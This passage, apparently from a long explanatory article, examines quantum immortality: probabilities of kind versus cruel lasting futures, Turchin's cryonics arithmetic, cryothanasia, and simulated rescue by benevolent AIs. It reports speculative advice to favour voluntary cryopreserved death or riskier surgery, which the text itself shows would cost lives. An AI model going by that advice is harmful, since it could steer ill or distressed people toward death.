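Rescue may also not be the most probable strange outcome. Turchin reports that Allan Randall, a critic of quantum immortality, thought the most likely successors would be chaotic, random observers similar to Boltzmann brains (minds that form by chance out of disordered matter), rather than people who were eternally decrepit or resurrected by technology. In the discussion that Prince started, a participant called Brent imagined that someone who died of a heart attack might continue from the moment in 1965 when he ate a cheeseburger. Brent added that with such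 large gaps in memory, there is no well-defined "you" to continue.

### Kind and cruel futures that last

Only stable futures become more likely in this way, but they don't have to be pleasant. Let K be the measure of the stable futures in which a survivor is well, and C the measure of those in which she is in torment. After the unstable futures have died out, her chance of torment is C/(K + C), even if both kinds of stable future are extremely rare. If K is one in a billion and C is one in a trillion, her chance of torment is about 0.1 percent. If those figures are swapped, it is about 99.9 percent.

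There is some reason to expect K to be larger. Anyone who takes the trouble to revive a dead stranger probably wishes her well. Pain is also often a sign of damage, and damaged bodies don't last, so keeping a living body in pain for ever would require repairing it without relieving the pain. That doesn't protect a simulated mind, which needn't wear out however much it suffers. Its suffering could also continue without anyone intending it, if nobody switched the program off. These considerations make kindness seem more likely to me than cruelty, but they are much too weak to support a numerical estimate of the ratio.

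Survivors might also move in and out of torment. One reply to Zohar suggested that chance escapes and chance returns would eventually balance, leaving a person with a 50 percent chance of being in a bad situation. That is true only if moves in both directions are equally likely. If one well person in a million falls into torment each year and one tormented person in a thousand escapes, about 0.1 percent are in torment in the long run. But if nobody can escape and the well face a fixed risk of falling in, nearly everyone is eventually in torment, however small the risk. The security of the good futures therefore matters as much as their number. Even at 0.1 percent, a person who lived for ever would spend an average of one year in every thousand in torment, and the total would grow without limit.

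## What believers in the danger propose to do about it

Someone who conditions on survival can improve her prospects without making survival more likely. The remedies all raise K, the measure of the lasting futures in which she is well, relative to C, the measure of those in which she suffers. If C is one in a million and K is zero, she should be certain of torment. If she can raise K to one in a thousand, her chance of torment falls to about 0.1 percent, although she still dies in nearly every branch.

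Turchin calls multiverse immortality only a "Plan D". Plan A is to stay alive until a beneficial AI can stop ageing, Plan B is cryonics, and Plan C is digital immortality, in which a future AI rebuilds a person from the records she left behind. He thinks multiverse immortality is useful mainly because it makes the other plans more likely to work.

### The cryonics calculation

Cryonics is the practice of storing a body or brain at about −196 °C after death in the hope that someone can later repair and revive it, though no method of revival exists yet. Turchin and Chernyakov report in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* that human embryos have survived up to 24 years of cold storage. But freezing a whole body damages its cell membranes, and the chemicals that prevent ice from forming may be toxic.

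In the thread that Furcas started in 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, advised anyone worried about quantum torment to "just sign up for cryonics". He said he hoped that a dying person's last moments would then lead to futures with a much larger total measure than those in which she lingers.

Turchin puts numbers on this. He supposes that cryonics has a 0.1 percent chance of working and that a person has a one-in-a-million chance of living naturally until 2100, leaving aside new ways of extending life. If she signs up and is alive in 2100, the probability that cryonics got her there is

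0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.999.

Turchin gives multiverse immortality a credence of 0.5, so he puts her overall chance of revival at about 50 percent, 500 times the original figure.

A mortalist rejects the division. The futures in which someone revives the patient have a measure of 0.001 both before and after the calculation. Out of a thousand branches of equal measure, she stays dead in 999. Revival is a thousand times more likely than living naturally to 2100, but it is still far less likely than death.

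Turchin and Chernyakov write that for the person who signs up, "the multiverse will do the rest". They say that anyone who wants their friends to survive too must help pay for better technology, because an onlooker sees a friend revived in only one branch in a thousand.

Turchin also says that multiverse immortality raises the odds that cryonics will work to 50 percent, however small they were before. Even an immortalist should reject this. In Turchin's example, if revival had a one in ten million chance, it would account for only 9 percent of the cases in which someone reaches 2100, and living naturally would account for the rest.

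The kind of uncertainty that the 0.1 percent expresses also matters. The user Fivehundred asked Yudkowsky whether people should avoid finding out if cryonics preserves enough of the brain, so as not to rule out the worlds in which it does. Yudkowsky replied that this confused subjective probability with quantum measure. Someone who doesn't know whether cryonics works is probably already in a world where it works or in one where it doesn't. If present methods destroy memories, they do so in practically every branch, so there are almost no futures with a revived person to condition on.

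Miller and Turchin examine the same difficulty in *Quantum immortality* with a puzzle. A person will survive the night only if she has correctly guessed the tenth digit of π, which she doesn't know, or if seven coins all land heads. Her guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. If she survives, ordinary reasoning would make her about 93 percent confident in her guess. But the digit is the same in every branch, so it seems absurd for an immortalist to become confident of it before she goes to sleep. She should instead stay 90 percent sure that she guessed wrong and expect the coins to save her. Miller and Turchin find neither answer comfortable.

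If the 0.1 percent mostly reflects doubt about whether cryonics can work at all, then by the same reasoning the patient should remain almost certain that it can't, and expect to reach 2100 some other way. Turchin's 50 percent therefore holds only if cryonics works in some branches and not in others, which he doesn't show.

The calculation also depends on choosing 2100 as the date. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of living through each day, still ill, and a 0.1 percent chance of revival if she dies. The measure of her next experience is 0.1 for another day of illness and 0.0009 for revival. If she conditions only on having a next experience, she should be 99 percent confident of another day of illness, and should expect about 111 such days before she is revived. On these numbers, cryonics would shorten the decline that Lewis feared, but it would still last months.

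### Medical decisions

Turchin expects euthanasia to fail from the patient's point of view, so he recommends cryothanasia, meaning cryopreservation after a voluntary death, for terminally ill patients who would otherwise choose euthanasia. If such a patient is cryopreserved, he expects that in most of the futures where they survive, medicine will have found a cure.

All of this depends on conditioning on survival. A mortalist expects cryothanasia to end in death, apart from whatever small chance of revival cryonics offers. A patient who chose it while she still had time she valued would almost certainly lose that time and gain nothing.

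Turchin's advice on treatment could also lead to more deaths. He thinks that a cancer patient who believes in multiverse immortality should prefer risky surgery, which ends in either remission or death, to long chemotherapy, which could leave the patient in a damaged state for ever. Suppose that surgery cures 40 percent of patients and kills the rest, while with chemotherapy 50 percent are cured, 20 percent live but are chronically ill, and 30 percent die. If patients count only the outcomes they survive, their chance of a cure is 100 percent with surgery and 71 percent with chemotherapy. But of every hundred patients, 60 die with surgery and 30 with chemotherapy, so following Turchin's rule would cause 30 more deaths and 10 fewer cures.

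Even a convinced immortalist has reasons not to choose a treatment by this rule. Real operations are rarely all-or-nothing, because they can leave survivors badly injured. Turchin also accepts that most evolved human values are "world-caring", meaning they concern what happens across all the branches. A father who wants his children to grow up with him, for example, has to count the branches in which he dies. O'Brien's defence of immortalism in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* doesn't extend to slow deaths such as those from cancer.

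The idea has distressed some people who came across it. Furcas wrote of being "just terrified" and wanting the truth, not well-meaning lies. In 2013 a young woman in Istanbul wrote to a physics question-and-answer site at the University of Illinois because her boyfriend constantly worried that his consciousness would be trapped in pain after he died. Mike W. (2013), in *Quantum Suicide?*, replied that there was no reason to think quantum mechanics implied anything so horrible, and that it had no more tendency to produce misery than any other state. This is right about the physics, but it doesn't address the argument from conditioning on survival. A contributor to *How to cope with the possibility of immense suffering?* pointed out to another frightened reader that extreme uncertainty is no reason to sacrifice things one values, such as one's life.

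Neither side's argument gives anyone a reason for self-harm. Mortalists think death is a real and complete loss, and immortalists think a suicide attempt would only add to a person's suffering. Anyone frightened or in despair over these ideas should seek professional help.

### Small credences and huge stakes

Turchin rates eight choices according to whether multiverse immortality is true. He discusses euthanasia and cryothanasia only for terminally ill patients, so those ratings don't apply to anyone else.

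| Choice | If multiverse immortality is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing normally | Risk of eternal suffering | Neutral |
| Suicide | Very bad | Bad |
| Euthanasia | Very bad | Good |
| Life extension until advanced AI | Very good | Neutral |
| Cryonics | Very good | Neutral |
| Cryothanasia | Very good | Good |
| Digital immortality | Very good | Neutral |
| Merging with AI | Very good | Neutral |

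These ratings favour cryonics at any credence, because they make it never worse than ageing normally and possibly far better. But they leave out its financial cost, which makes it somewhat worse than neutral if it fails, and "very good" assumes that whoever revives the patient will treat her well.

Turchin argues that people who dismiss multiverse immortality as a probabilistic trick may face an "almost infinite negative cost". The expected loss from ignoring a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. If that loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at any credence above zero, whether 0.5 or one in a billion, so Turchin's arbitrary credence doesn't affect the result. But the same reasoning applies to every story about endless torment that nobody can completely rule out, including one in which cryonics causes it. Signing up for cryonics and refusing it would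 then both carry an infinite expected loss, and the calculation would give no reason to choose one over the other.

If the loss is enormous but finite, the value of a precaution depends on whether it makes torment more or less likely. Suppose the loss is a billion years of suffering and the credence in the danger is 0.5. A precaution that lowers the chance of torment by one in a million then prevents 500 expected years of suffering, and one that raises the chance by the same amount adds 500. Nobody can estimate the effects of cryonics that precisely.

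Cryonics might make things worse. Suppose that without it a patient would decline for fifty years before being rescued in some more exotic way, and that with it she would have a 0.1 percent chance of waking up in the hands of someone who tortures her for a million years. The expected suffering with cryonics is then a thousand years, twenty times as much as without it, unless the other kind of rescue is also dangerous. Miller and Turchin later argued that someone who survives indefinitely was probably born into a world where life extension succeeds, so eternal ageing is unlikely. But they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out worlds of extreme suffering. If they are right, the remaining danger is a lasting, cruel future, against which cryonics offers little protection.

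Mortalists would not do the calculation. A commenter on *The map of quantum big world immortality* argued that people should take the same attitude to a branch of extremely low measure as to an event of extremely low probability.

In the 2012 thread, Vladimir Nesov concluded that planning for survival isn't worth the effort while survival is so improbable, and that people should start only if they find themselves in a branch where they have survived. This is sensible about most things, but it is a weak objection to cryonics, because a patient who waits that long may be too ill to arrange it. A mortalist might still sign up if she thinks a 0.1 percent chance of a much longer life is worth the price.

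### Rescue by simulation

Yudkowsky, who had signed up for cryonics, wrote that he was "a bit worried about what happens to everyone else". He suggested that once a dying person's measure is small enough, a future civilisation with powerful computers could simulate her and add an experience of being rescued. Suppose she lingers in branches with a total measure of one in a trillion, and a civilisation in branches with a measure of one in a billion simulates her next moment. About 99.9 percent of her next moments, by measure, would then be in the simulation. The rescue works only if the simulated person counts as a continuation of the dying one, and Yudkowsky left open how much causal continuity that takes.

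He saw two difficulties. The first is that some ways of dying strip away the detail of a person's experience before her measure is small enough for a rescue. Her last moments would then be indistinguishable from many other people's, so a rescuer could save them only as a group. The second is that it is unclear how much of any one person would come back, since the shared moment would contain few of the memories that set those people apart.

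The other difficulty is that anyone with enough computing power could try to "grab a share of your soul", and not all of them would be nice by human standards. Even a well-meaning rescuer might impose its own values. Yudkowsky's example was the Babyeaters, an alien species in his fiction. Humans who rescued one out of kindness wouldn't let it go on eating babies. A person who relies on being rescued by simulation can't choose her rescuer and has no way to leave a bad one.

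### Copying the moment when the pain stops

In *Back to the Future*, Turchin proposes a similar rescue for people being tortured by a cruel AI. A benevolent AI in another part of the multiverse would create many versions of the victim's next observer-moment, in which she remembers the pain but no longer feels it. She couldn't know which of these moments would be hers, and Turchin calls this ignorance about which copy one is "indexical uncertainty."

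Suppose a benevolent AI creates 999 copies of a suffering person whose pain has been relieved, alongside one who is still in pain. If she is equally likely to continue as any of them, she has a 99.9 percent chance of immediate relief. The AI then does the same for the copy still in pain, so her chance of being in pain after two steps is one in a million. Even with only one relieved copy at each step, the chance would fall to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

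The benevolent AI doesn't know who is suffering elsewhere and can't contact them. Turchin therefore wants many such AIs to generate possible minds at random, dividing the work without communicating and relying on each other to do their share. This could take almost all the resources of the observable universe. A cruel AI could also use the method in reverse. If it made 8,991 tormented copies against the 999 relieved ones, the chance of relief would fall to 10 percent. Turchin assumes that cruel AIs are rare enough for the benevolent ones to win, but concedes that a cruel AI could succeed by spending all its resources on one randomly chosen victim. He also warns against making any AI carry out the plan before it is superintelligent and has proved to be benevolent.

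An earlier forum version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, proposed that the AI copy the painful moment itself, which would have multiplied the suffering a thousandfold. After commenters objected, Turchin changed the plan so that the AI would copy only the moment after the painful one.

That change doesn't help the unrelieved copy. With or without the plan, one person is in pain now and one is in pain a moment later. The plan adds 999 people who feel well, which improves the average but doesn't change the amount of suffering. One commenter called it "an algorithmic trick without ethical value". Turchin conceded that the plan can't reduce the number of suffering moments, but replied that it gives each sufferer an immediate way out and that the joy of rescue adds to the total welfare. His critic answered that an AI could add just as much welfare by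 creating happy people who had no connection with the victim.

A user called Mestroyer made the more general point in the 2012 thread that how much people care about a version of themselves who is being tortured shouldn't depend on what happens in other branches. If that is right, adding good futures can change what a person should expect, but it can't make the bad ones matter less. Cryonics has the same limit, because it takes effect only in branches where the patient has died and doesn't change the branches where she lingers.
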